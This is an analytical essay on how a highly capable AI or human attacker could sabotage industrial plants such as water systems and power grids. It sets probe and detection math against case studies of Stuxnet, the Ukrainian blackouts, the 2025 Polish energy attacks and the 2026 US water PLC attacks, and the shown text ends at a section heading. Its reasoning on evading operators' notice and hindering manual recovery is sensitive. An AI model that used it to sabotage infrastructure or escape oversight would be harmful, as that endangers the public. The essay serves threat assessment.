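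If a manual shows that the first four outputs always drive inlet valves and the other four drive outlet valves, 4! × 4! = 576 possibilities remain. The attacker could then watch three valves move in each group and work out the fourth by elimination. Real wiring is often less arbitrary than this model assumes. If an electrician followed the order of the drawings, an attacker who was good at guessing could exploit the pattern, but would still have to check for exceptions.

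| What the attacker wants to know | Can manuals and standards supply it? | Where else it might be |
|---|---|---|
| The format of commands that a controller accepts | Usually, if it uses a published protocol | Recorded network traffic |
| What a vendor's ready-made control function does | Largely, once the attacker has recognised it | The controller's program |
| How chlorine dosing works in general | Yes | Textbooks |
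| Which output opens which valve | Only as a guess from common practice | Labelled program files, wiring drawings, or watching the plant |
| Current alarm limits and targets | Only the factory defaults | The controller, or the historian |
| What the night shift does when an alarm sounds | Only the recommended practice | Site procedures, emails, or the staff |
| Whether someone has closed a hand valve | No | Sensor readings, or someone who goes to look |

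*ProvICS* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, makes roughly the same distinction. It assumes an attacker who already knows the standard industrial protocols but may still scan a site's controllers to learn which registers (numbered memory locations) they use. Even Stuxnet's builders needed data from their target.

It is less clear how much an attacker can automate. Green and colleagues found on their rig that no single source gives an attacker enough information. *PCaaD* (2021) starts from that difficulty but shows that an attacker can remotely recognise standard library functions in a controller, then use them to extract process data and settings. Its automated method is meant to work across different sites. This makes the vendor's manuals more useful, since the same library function may appear in hundreds of plants, but the attacker must still reach each controller and read its settings.

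*Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) disputes that attackers need detailed knowledge at all. Its attacker wants only to destabilise the process, and has an abstract map of which sensors and targets affect which control decisions, and which controls drive which equipment. With this map, the method could still identify attacks among the three fastest available under the same conditions. This is good evidence that some physical harm requires less knowledge than people had assumed. But the map is itself information about the site, and an attacker who wants a specific result, such as making the hill tank overflow at midnight without anyone noticing, needs to know more than one who only wants to destabilise the process.

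### Probes that someone might notice

An attacker can obtain a missing fact by trying something small, such as changing a setting slightly and seeing which reading moves. Each such probe might attract attention. If the staff notice any one probe with probability *p*, and the probes are independent, the chance that all *n* go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent:

- 200 probes all go unnoticed 0.99^200 ≈ 13 percent of the time.
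- 50 probes all go unnoticed 0.99^50 ≈ 61 percent of the time.

Better reasoning helps an intruder here by reducing the number of probes it needs. Suppose a mediocre intruder needs 200 probes to understand the plant, while a superintelligence can draw the same conclusions from 50. With the same chance of detection per probe, the superintelligence is more than four times as likely to finish undetected. Making each probe harder to notice would help about as much. At *p* = 0.25 percent, 200 probes would also go unnoticed about 61 percent of the time.

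Real probes aren't independent. An operator who sees one odd reading may watch more closely, making the next probe riskier, or may blame a faulty sensor and ignore the next ten odd readings. In the model, the attack also ends when someone notices a probe, but in practice someone has to understand what they've noticed and act on it. At a small plant where nobody reads the logs, *p* might be close to zero, and even a clumsy intruder could probe for weeks.

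An attacker is far more likely to be noticed when attacking many sites than when attacking one. If the attacker needs 50 probes at each of 50 plants, the chance that all 2,500 go unnoticed is about 1 in 80 billion. Still, on average about 30 of the 50 plants would notice nothing. Whether the attack fails depends on whether the first plant to notice warns the others in time, and on whether the attacker needs all 50.

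### Long chains of steps

Reliability works in a similar way. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, the length of one simulated company network used to test AI models, and one failure ends the attempt. If each step independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole intrusion succeeds about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 72 percent of the time. A modest gain in skill at each step can look like a sudden leap in what an AI can do.

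In practice, an intruder who fails at a step can often try again. How much this helps depends on whether failures have consequences. In the table, each try still has a 95 percent chance of success.

| What happens after a failed try | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| The attack ends | 19% |
| One harmless retry at each step | 92% |
| One retry at each step, but each failed try has a 20% chance of ending the attack | 68% |
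| Unlimited retries, with the same 20% risk | 72% |

When failures are harmless, persistence makes up for most of the lack of skill. Once failures carry a risk, even unlimited retries can't raise the intruder's chance of success above 72 percent, and to do better he has to fail less often or more quietly. The table also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. That may be true of an unreliable exploit, but it isn't true of a step that requires a fact the intruder doesn't have, because he will keep failing for the same reason.

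An AI agent's risk of failure seems to fall as a task proceeds, according to an analysis by Gus Hamilton that Ord now accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord (2025) had earlier found, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, that a constant chance of failure for each minute of work, measured by how long a human would take, explained results on a set of research and engineering tasks fairly well. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at about 6 percent of four-hour tasks if the risk were constant, and at about 20 percent under Hamilton's typical estimate for AI agents.

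This makes long attacks more feasible than the constant-failure model implies, but it also makes very high reliability harder to reach. Under the constant-failure model, the same agent would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of up to about 52 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds under the newer one. Ord warns that there isn't yet enough data to determine which of several models is right at that extreme. The tasks also didn't include operators who might notice a failed attempt.

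### Thinking time and waiting time

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of an attack. If an attack requires *T* days of thinking at human speed and then *W* days of waiting, an AI that thinks *s* times faster needs *T*/*s* + *W* days. If a human team would spend 100 days thinking and 60 days waiting, an AI that thinks ten times faster would need 70 days. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would need just over 60 days, and no amount of extra speed could bring the total below 60.

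At the water plant, the intruder might be waiting for the maintenance contractor's monthly login, or for the next scheduled outage, when engineers will load a new program into the PLC. An attacker could shorten or avoid some of this waiting. A convincing fault report might bring the contractor online today, and a cleverer attacker might find a route that doesn't need him. An AI with many copies could also wait at a thousand plants at once. This wouldn't shorten the sixty days at each plant, but the AI could be ready at all of them on the same day.

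Working faster also lowers the risk of discovery. An intruder who stays inside the network and has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being discovered each day has about a 45 percent chance of staying hidden for 160 days and about a 74 percent chance for 60 days. An attacker who copies the files and studies them elsewhere gains less from speed, because he isn't exposed while he studies them.

Checking an idea can take longer than having it. Anthropic's model found its attack on seven-round AES in a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it against a small version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the key. An attacker with a replica of the plant could test a plan in the same way. Without one, he could use a simulation, but it would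 be only as accurate as his knowledge of the site, and he could settle any remaining doubts only by trying the plan on the plant itself.

Physical processes also run at their own pace. If the hill tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and the pump can add at most 50 an hour, filling it from empty takes at least 20 hours, no matter who controls the pump. An operator may look at the gauge in that time. But a circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

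## What investigations of carefully prepared attacks found

Real attacks show how much waiting and probing attackers have had to do, while invented numbers can only illustrate how these would hold an attacker back. Investigators have reconstructed a handful of attacks on industrial plants in detail and linked most of them to states. People planned all of these attacks, so they aren't direct evidence of what a superintelligence could do. But they do show what stopped or limited skilled attackers, and we can ask whether a more intelligent attacker would have got past each obstacle.

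### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant enriched uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which are tall metal tubes that spin at 63,000 revolutions a minute. The centrifuges were an old design and often broke. Iran kept the plant running by making centrifuges faster than they failed and by fitting valves that could isolate a faulty one. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed what the malware did from its code, the physics of enrichment and pictures of the plant. He found two very different attacks, the earlier about ten times as complex as the later.

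The earlier version, which someone uploaded to a virus-scanning website in 2007, took over the controllers that ran the protective valves. It waited for a particular combination of conditions, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room in a loop. Then it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and the pressure rose. Separate devices should have released the extra pressure, but Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware recalibrated their sensors so that any pressure would register as normal.

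The attack required very detailed knowledge of the plant. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working copy of a centrifuge cascade, filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. Even then, the attack was fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, and that change alone would have made the attack useless.

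The version of Stuxnet that appeared in 2009 was much simpler. About once a month it either ran the rotors a third too fast for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. It spread between Windows computers using several zero-days, but it needed none on the industrial controllers, because the attackers could do what they wanted with the product's ordinary features. They got into Natanz by infecting contractors' laptops and USB sticks, which were less well protected than the plant and which the contractors were allowed to connect there.

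No public information shows how much damage Stuxnet did or how many controllers it infected, and the centrifuge problems that international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about two years. He believes the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, so that Iran's engineers would blame themselves. Sudden destruction might not have achieved more, since Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock in the summer of 2010.

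Stuxnet is therefore the clearest case of attackers designing a chosen physical effect, the third of the four outcomes, even though we can't measure how fully they achieved it. Langner estimates that well over half of its development cost went into hiding it, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could mount such an attack for much less.

### Ukraine

Within 30 minutes on the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The most detailed public reconstruction is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Two of the report's three authors, Lee and Assante, had published the two-stage model of industrial attacks the year before.

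The attackers seem to have got in more than six months earlier by emailing infected Office documents to staff. A pop-up encouraged the reader to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. The investigators saw no exploit code. The attackers then stole passwords and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote access. Each company managed its grid with a different system, so the attackers had to learn three. They also wrote malicious firmware (software built into a device) for the converters that pass commands to substations. E-ISAC and SANS have high confidence that the attackers tested the firmware beforehand, but they infer this from how professional the rest of the attack was, and nobody has found the test equipment.

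On the day, the attackers caused the blackout manually. They locked the operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers through the same kind of screens the operators used, taking at least 27 substations offline. To slow the recovery, they wiped computers, ruined the converters so that nobody could close the breakers remotely, set the backup power in at least one company's buildings to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

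The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, although they were still running their grids under constraints two months later. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. They consider long-term reconnaissance the attackers' strongest capability, ahead of any tool or technical skill. They also note that the three companies were attractive targets because their automation allowed someone to open breakers remotely. The staff could recover partly because they still knew how to operate the grids without that automation.

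The next attack was more automated, with malware sending the commands to the breakers. At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a substation of Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, lost power, blacking out part of Kyiv. According to Slowik (2018), who then worked at Dragos, the utility switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. The security company ESET, which discovered the malware, named it Industroyer, and Dragos called it CrashOverride. According to a later analysis by E-ISAC and SANS, ESET thought it highly probable that the attackers had used it in the blackout. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the attack's direct effects "rather unimpressive" considering what the malware could have done.

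In *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos was more worried about reuse, describing the malware as a framework that could be adapted to grids in other countries. It expected the resulting outages to last hours or a few days rather than weeks. In a public statement about the malware, Dragos added that grid operators regularly train to restore power after storms that cause outages of similar size.

Slowik later inferred from the malware's code that the blackout was only the first step of a more ambitious attack. The malware included a tool for disabling protective relays, devices that open a breaker when they sense a dangerous current. SecurityWeek reports that the tool relied on a known vulnerability in relays made by Siemens. If the operators had hurried to restore power while the relays were disabled, a fault on the line might have damaged expensive equipment. But this phase failed, according to Dragos's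 summary of the reassessment. The attackers had made a coding mistake in converting network addresses, so the tool's messages didn't reach the relays.

Attackers went after protective equipment again in 2017, planting malware now known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their tampering made the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation exposed the malware. What the attackers meant to do next remains unknown. In April 2022, defenders in Ukraine stopped Industroyer2, a successor to the 2016 malware, before it could cut the power at high-voltage substations. That October, hackers opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation by misusing its own control software. They did so during a wave of Russian missile strikes, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm they caused.

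### Poland

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 are a recent example of how far skilled attackers can get against many sites at once. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, published a first account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, in January 2026. It covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company that seems to have been a target of opportunity.

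The wind and solar farms all had the same type of firewall, with a login page on the internet that asked only for a password. Companies in the industry often use one password at several sites, so a single stolen password may have let the attackers into many of them. Inside, the attackers found equipment that still had the maker's default passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some controllers, deleted the files on others and reset the communication devices. They automated some of this, working through the devices in order of network address. The default password didn't work on some operator computers. The attackers tried to guess the password, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

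The grid companies lost contact with the farms, which went on generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers' access put generation at risk, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. The Record reports that a senior minister had claimed the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's analysis doesn't support that claim, at least for the wind and solar farms.

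At the large heat plant, an intruder had been stealing passwords and looking through systems with "scada" in their names since the spring. CERT Polska can't be certain that the same group came back in late 2025. On 29 December the attackers tried to destroy the data on the plant's computers with a wiper, a program that overwrites files. The wiper had started running on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to its decoy files and stopped it. The attackers tried a slightly different version later that day, which also failed. They also attacked some server disks directly, but the plant kept supplying heat.

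The wiper at the manufacturing company contains one of the few traces of AI in these cases. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the function that overwrites files, because its comments are nonsensical and its style differs from the rest of the program. The function skips parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this makes it significantly slower than overwriting the whole file.

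An attack on a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, became known only later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it to one of the wind farms. From there the attackers reached a private mobile-data network that a grid company used for its equipment. They scanned that network from 18 December onwards and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control systems. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had used this route.

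The attackers spent about a week exploring. Early on 29 December they switched several Siemens controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. They also tried to reach some motor drives, but contacted them on the wrong network port, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. The operators began recovery at about 7:30 by resetting the controllers and loading backups of their programs. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity.

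Investigators disagree about who did it. CERT Polska tied the January findings to a group called Static Tundra, while ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Polish government formally blamed Russia's Federal Security Service in July. Static Tundra is also known as Havex, the name of the spying campaign that had no documented second stage in 2015. If CERT Polska is right, this would be the group's first publicly described destructive attack, and its ten years without a known attack did not show that it was unable or unwilling to carry one out.

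### Which failures more intelligence would have prevented

The table covers Stuxnet, the first two Ukrainian attacks and the Polish attacks on energy sites.

| Attack | Preparation | Role of people | Intended effect | Actual effect | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Years of intelligence; probably tests on a working copy of a cascade | Contractors unknowingly carried it in | Wear out centrifuges without revealing why | Uncertain; perhaps a two-year delay | Earlier version depended on the exact plant layout; later version was easier to notice |
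| Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months; three control systems to learn; firmware probably tested | Attackers opened breakers through operators' screens | A blackout and a slow recovery | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | Staff restored power manually |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Length unclear; malware that could operate breakers | Malware sent the commands once people had put it in place | A blackout, then probably damage to equipment | A brief blackout in part of Kyiv | Coding mistake in the relay attack; staff began restoring power within 30 minutes |
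| Poland, wind and solar farms | At least three weeks at some sites | Attackers logged in; software did some of the damage | Destroy control equipment | Grid companies lost contact; generation continued | Farms could run without the damaged devices; changed passwords protected some computers |
| Poland, large heat plant | Up to nine months, if one group was responsible throughout | Attackers moved through the network and launched the wiper | Destroy data | Heat supply unaffected | Security software stopped the wiper |
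| Poland, smaller heat plant | Eleven days from first scan to attack | Attackers explored for a week; operators repaired the damage during the attack | Disrupt the plant | Turbine and water treatment stopped for a short time; customers unaffected | Backups worked; reconnaissance was incomplete |

A more intelligent attacker would probably have avoided the coding mistake in 2016. A test on one real relay or a careful second reading of the code would have exposed it. An AI that can find flaws that people missed in an operating system for 27 years would presumably catch an address in the wrong format. But avoiding the mistake wouldn't have guaranteed physical damage. Disabling a relay does no harm until there is a fault on the line, so the attackers would still have depended on the state of the grid and on what the operators did next.

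The failed wiper is a less obvious case. If the time stamps in the files are genuine, the attackers prepared their revised version within hours. They removed a shutdown command and added a five-second pause, but the security software still stopped it. A cleverer attacker might have worked out what had raised the alarm, and a faster one could have tried more versions before the staff shut it out. Better still, the attacker could have tested the wiper against the same security product in advance. But the defenders could improve too, and they only had to keep catching a program designed to change thousands of files.

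Intelligence could partly make up for missing knowledge about a plant. The wrong port at the smaller heat plant was a careless mistake that the attackers could have corrected with one more scan. Learning three grid management systems may have taken the 2015 attackers weeks, but an AI that had read the manuals might need an afternoon. It might also find more in public sources than people expect. Equipment vendors had posted lists of the Ukrainian companies' devices and software versions online. Langner thought the design of Natanz was a secret beyond his reach until he found that Iranian television had broadcast it. Going through the footage frame by frame, he could read the arrangement of the centrifuges and the pressure in each stage from the control-room screens.

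Footage like that shows how a plant is laid out, but not how long a rotor lasts under extra pressure. The Stuxnet team apparently had to build a cascade to find out. A superintelligence with a good enough simulation might need fewer tests, especially on common equipment whose physics is well understood. It would still need current information about the plant to know that Iran had rearranged its centrifuges last month.

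The preparation times don't measure how much work the attacks needed. At the large Polish heat plant, an intruder copied the whole password database in July, and investigators saw no further activity until late in the year. The attacks then came during a spell of snow and low temperatures. The attackers may well have been waiting for winter, and greater intelligence would not have shortened that wait. At the smaller plant, they went from first scan to attack in eleven days, with the last recorded reconnaissance on Christmas Day. An AI might have done that reconnaissance in hours, but finishing early at one target would have gained the attackers little, since they wanted to hit all their targets on the same day.

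Extra intelligence would have helped the attackers least against manual restoration. In Ukraine, the staff could operate the grid without the control systems the attackers had taken over. In Poland, they had copies of the controllers' programs and knew how to load them. Attackers can plan for manual restoration. Those in 2015 ruined the converters, and the relay attack of 2016 seems to have been an attempt to make the repair work itself cause damage. A superintelligence would probably think of better ways to hinder restoration, but each would have to work against people who can walk up to the equipment. In both countries, the attackers lost much of their ability to interfere once the staff stopped relying on the network.

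The small effects of these attacks may also understate what the attackers could do. Langner thinks the Stuxnet team held back on purpose. The attackers in the Polish case may have had the access to interrupt generation at some wind farms, but they broke the communication equipment instead. We don't know whether they lacked the knowledge, ran out of time or had orders not to go further. Better planning would change the result if they lacked knowledge or time, but if they were following orders, they would only need different ones.

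### Does different equipment still protect plants?

Such attacks took so much work partly because plants differed from one another. According to a Japanese-language account on the news site HeadTopics, Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told a press briefing in November 2026 that infrastructure varied by country and industry from the 1980s until about 2021. A substation in Washington had different equipment and communication methods from one in Tokyo, and electricity, water, oil and gas had little in common. Anyone who wanted to cause physical destruction therefore had to build each attack afresh. Lee's end date implies that standard equipment is removing the protection that this variety gave, but the account doesn't give his evidence for the date. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it benefits if customers worry about such attacks.

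Langner thought the protection had mostly gone by 2013. He wrote that modern plants use standard designs from a handful of vendors in each industry, often with similar or identical configurations, so an engineer who knows one power plant's control system can use most of that knowledge at the next. He considered Natanz a misleading example because it was unique. He expected later attackers to give up some of Stuxnet's precision and reliability to hit many ordinary sites at once, and he argued that this wouldn't need a state's resources.

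Attacking many sites takes less work if they all use the same type of controller. Suppose an attacker needs 100 days to develop an attack on one type of controller and 10 more days to fit it to each site. If thirty sites each use a different type of controller, attacking them all would take 30 × (100 + 10) = 3,300 days. If they all use the same type, the attacker would develop the attack only once, and the total would be 100 + 30 × 10 = 400 days.

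An AI that did all this work a hundred times faster would need 33 days for the thirty different sites, much less than the 400 days that human attackers would need for thirty identical ones. So even if Lee is wrong about standardisation, varied equipment would protect us less against an attacker that can build each new attack quickly. This holds only for the thinking and programming. If the attacker had to buy each new type of controller and watch it fail, variety would still slow the attacker down.

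The Polish attacks fit Langner's prediction quite well. Most of the farms had controllers from one manufacturer, and all of them had the same make of firewall and serial communication device. The attackers used the same methods against that communication equipment at the smaller heat plant. Because the sites shared equipment, the attackers could reuse a method for breaking a device across thirty of them.

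The ability to disable equipment transferred easily from one site to another. Stopping a Siemens controller works much the same way in any plant, whatever the controller is running. The attackers reached more than 30 sites in one day, but CERT Polska describes no attempt to make a turbine or any other machine fail in a specific way. Langner had warned that attacking many power stations or substations at once could set off a cascading failure of the grid. The Polish farms provided too small a share of the supply for that, so the case doesn't test his warning.

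### Attacks that nobody has counted

The known attacks aren't a fair sample of those that states have attempted. Attacks that cause a blackout or fail conspicuously get investigated, but one that succeeds quietly may look like bad luck. The first version of Stuxnet sat in a public collection of suspicious files for about six years before anyone recognised it, and Langner thinks it might never have been recognised if its makers hadn't later released the cruder version. Other attacks as careful as that one could still be mistaken for unreliable equipment.

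Abandoned operations are missing from the public record as well. If a team spent two years trying to understand a refinery and gave up, there would be no damage to investigate and probably no report. Leaving out abandoned attempts makes physical sabotage look easier than it is, while leaving out hidden successes makes it look harder. Nobody knows which group is larger, so we can't use the public cases to calculate what share of such attacks succeed.

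Even when investigators know an attack took place, they often have to work with whatever evidence the attackers left. In Poland the attackers reset the firewalls and destroyed the controller they had used to enter the smaller heat plant. The operators then erased more evidence by resetting the Siemens controllers, which was the right decision because people needed heat. CERT Polska took more than three months to trace the attack from the stopped turbine back to the wind farm. In the announcement accompanying its findings, *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), CERT Polska says the campaign proved considerably more complex than the team had first believed.

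Investigators could easily have missed this part of the campaign. Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller plant that day, and the company assumed one of them had caused the shutdown by mistake. It told CERT Polska about the shutdown only for information. The investigators looked further because they knew other energy sites had come under attack the same morning.

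## Attacks through exposed devices, stolen passwords and office networks

Many attackers have disrupted infrastructure with far less preparation than Stuxnet or the Ukrainian blackouts required. Some found a controller on the open internet. Others logged in with a stolen password, or broke into an office network without tampering with the machinery.

### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

On 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that a pump had stopped working. Crews took the treatment plant offline, and the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Staff disconnected the faulty system, loaded a backup and had the plant running again about an hour and a half later, the mayor confirmed in CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Nobody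 lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds about two days' supply.

Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota water systems that attackers hit on 26 and 27 July, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). In Plymouth, two water towers and several sewage pumping stations had trouble with their cellular connections, and staff ran the system by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain had problems with their automated controls but kept the water flowing, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, the state counted every system where investigators found malicious activity, so the figure doesn't mean 30 towns lost service.

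*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published by the FBI and EPA on 30 July, describes the method. The attackers looked for two models of Rockwell Automation PLC that anyone could reach over the internet. They changed each device's network address and set a password on it. The plant's other computers could then no longer reach the device at its old address, and engineers couldn't log in to restore it. The FBI and EPA describe the attackers as "turning on" passwords, which suggests that some of the devices had none.

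Such a simple change could have physical effects at the imagined water plant. Suppose a PLC at the hill tank reports the water level to another PLC at the pump. If an attacker changes the tank PLC's address, the pump PLC stops receiving readings. Depending on how the engineer programmed it, the pump PLC might stop the pump, and the tank would slowly drain, or it might keep the pump running until the tank overflowed. The attacker wouldn't need to know which would happen. Utilities have reported both pressure loss and flooding to the FBI, although the FBI and EPA don't explain how each happened. They say the effects depended on the model of PLC, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

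Pressure loss can endanger health, because the pressure in a pipe keeps untreated groundwater from seeping in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, officials issued a brief boil-water notice after a pumping station failed overnight.

More attacks came to light over the following weeks. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks to the FBI. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, all still operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). A few days later, unnamed sources told CBS News that at least a dozen states had reported attacks (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). In August, CISA said that attackers had targeted more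 than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, commonly through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Robert Lee of Dragos told NPR he couldn't recall another time when so many targets had their operations affected at once.

A hundred is still only about one in 1,500 of the roughly 151,000 US water plants that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts. Nobody has published how many devices the attackers tried, so we can't tell how often they failed.

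Some utilities may not have known they were exposed. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors had installed modems that might not appear in a utility's records, so even well-run organisations needed to check. The FBI and EPA added that contractors had set up several customers' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers repeat a success elsewhere. The same weakness helped the attackers in Poland, where one method worked at many wind and solar farms.

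Other attackers had been more careful. FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory updated four days before the Minnesota attacks, describes a campaign that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The hackers used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to exposed PLCs and copy the project files, which contain a controller's program and settings. They then altered or deleted parts of the program and falsified what operators saw on their screens. At one site they loaded a new program that still did the PLC's ordinary job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

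This is much closer to the second stage of an industrial attack than changing an address is. The changes also disabled alarms and shutdown logic, so a process could become unsafe without anyone noticing. But these changes were inside the PLC, so separate safety equipment such as the stand-alone chlorine meter would still work. The agencies describe operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, which is much less serious than a town receiving the wrong dose of chlorine.

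It isn't clear whether the two campaigns were connected, and officials had not publicly linked the Minnesota attacks to the earlier ones when The Hacker News reported on them. At least one organisation hit in the July water attacks also found altered project files, after noticing that programs differed across several sites, so someone in that campaign may have been attempting more than a lockout.

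### Who attacked the water systems, and did they use AI?

The FBI and EPA did not name a country in their July notice. Investigators suspected Iran, which had been at war with the United States since February, but CBS News' sources said investigators were also examining whether someone else had tried to make the attacks look Iranian to inflame the conflict. An unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In mid-August, news outlets reported that two Iran-linked groups, APT Iran and CyberAv3ngers, had claimed responsibility for the attack on Minnesota, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The claim is weak evidence because hacking groups gain publicity even from false claims. The July advisory lists APT Iran as another name for CyberAv3ngers, so the two may be the same group.

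The case against Iran was somewhat stronger by late November, when NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) reported that US officials and cybersecurity experts believed Iranian hackers were responsible. The Homeland Security Secretary also told Congress that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iran criminals had increasingly focused on sectors including water and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. That statement was about the war in general, not about what happened in July. Iran is the leading suspect, but much of the public case rests on officials' stated beliefs and unnamed sources.

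If a state team did carry out the attacks, it may have had skills that it didn't use. The lockouts required little skill. In a 2026 alert, EPA recommended that utilities protect against what it called "low-level cyberattacks" with basic measures such as replacing default passwords and taking equipment off the public internet.

There is also no public finding that the attackers used AI. The FBI, EPA and CISA don't mention AI in their notices about the water attacks. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) discusses the attacks alongside warnings about AI, and quotes an executive at the security company Darktrace who says AI makes attackers faster. *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) links to a separate government warning about hackers using AI-generated tools against PLCs, but doesn't connect those hackers to the July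 campaign. In a different case, AI-assisted hackers broke into a Mexican water utility.

The attackers may have used AI without leaving any sign of it. A language model could easily write a program that works through a list of addresses and changes the same settings on each device, but so could a moderately capable programmer. Evidence that the attackers used AI therefore wouldn't show that the campaign had depended on it.

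### Earlier attacks on water plants

The best-known precedent is from Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where in November 2023 CyberAv3ngers broke into a controller at a pumping station and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. The attackers chose their targets by brand, and Aliquippa seems to have mattered to them only because its controller came from Unitronics, an Israeli company. The wider campaign compromised at least 75 devices, and according to the July advisory, the hackers replaced the working programs on Unitronics controllers with malicious ones.

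In January 2024, a water tank in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, overflowed for half an hour or more after hackers got into the system that controlled it. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of someone changing settings on the town's control screens. The security company Mandiant later linked the group's online accounts to the Russian military intelligence unit that Western governments blame for the Ukrainian blackouts.

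Muleshoe is hard to classify because the hackers may have meant the tank to overflow, which would make it a chosen physical effect, or they may just have changed whatever the screen let them change. Either way, they didn't have to deal with the unlabelled addresses that Green and colleagues describe. Designers label the pumps and tanks on an operator's screen so that tired staff can understand it. An intruder who reaches that screen therefore gets much of the process knowledge without having to work it out.

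Cyberattacks have also affected water systems in Europe. According to Newsday, Danish authorities said a 2024 attack on a water company left some houses without water, and Norwegian authorities linked Russia to an April 2025 hack that affected the flow of water from a dam.

A standard example of hackers trying to poison a town's water may not have involved an attacker. In February 2021, the sheriff responsible for Oldsmar, Florida, announced that someone had remotely raised the water plant's target for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to adjust acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the change and immediately reversed it. In 2023, however, the former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and suggested that an employee had made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion.

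Oldsmar therefore isn't evidence that a hacker came close to poisoning a town. Even by the original account, the change would have taken more than a day to affect the water reaching homes, and the sheriff said other checks would have caught it. The case does show how easily a mistake can look like an attack when a plant allows remote access and keeps poor records. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the company mistook an attack for a contractor's error.

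### Refrigerators and a British power plant

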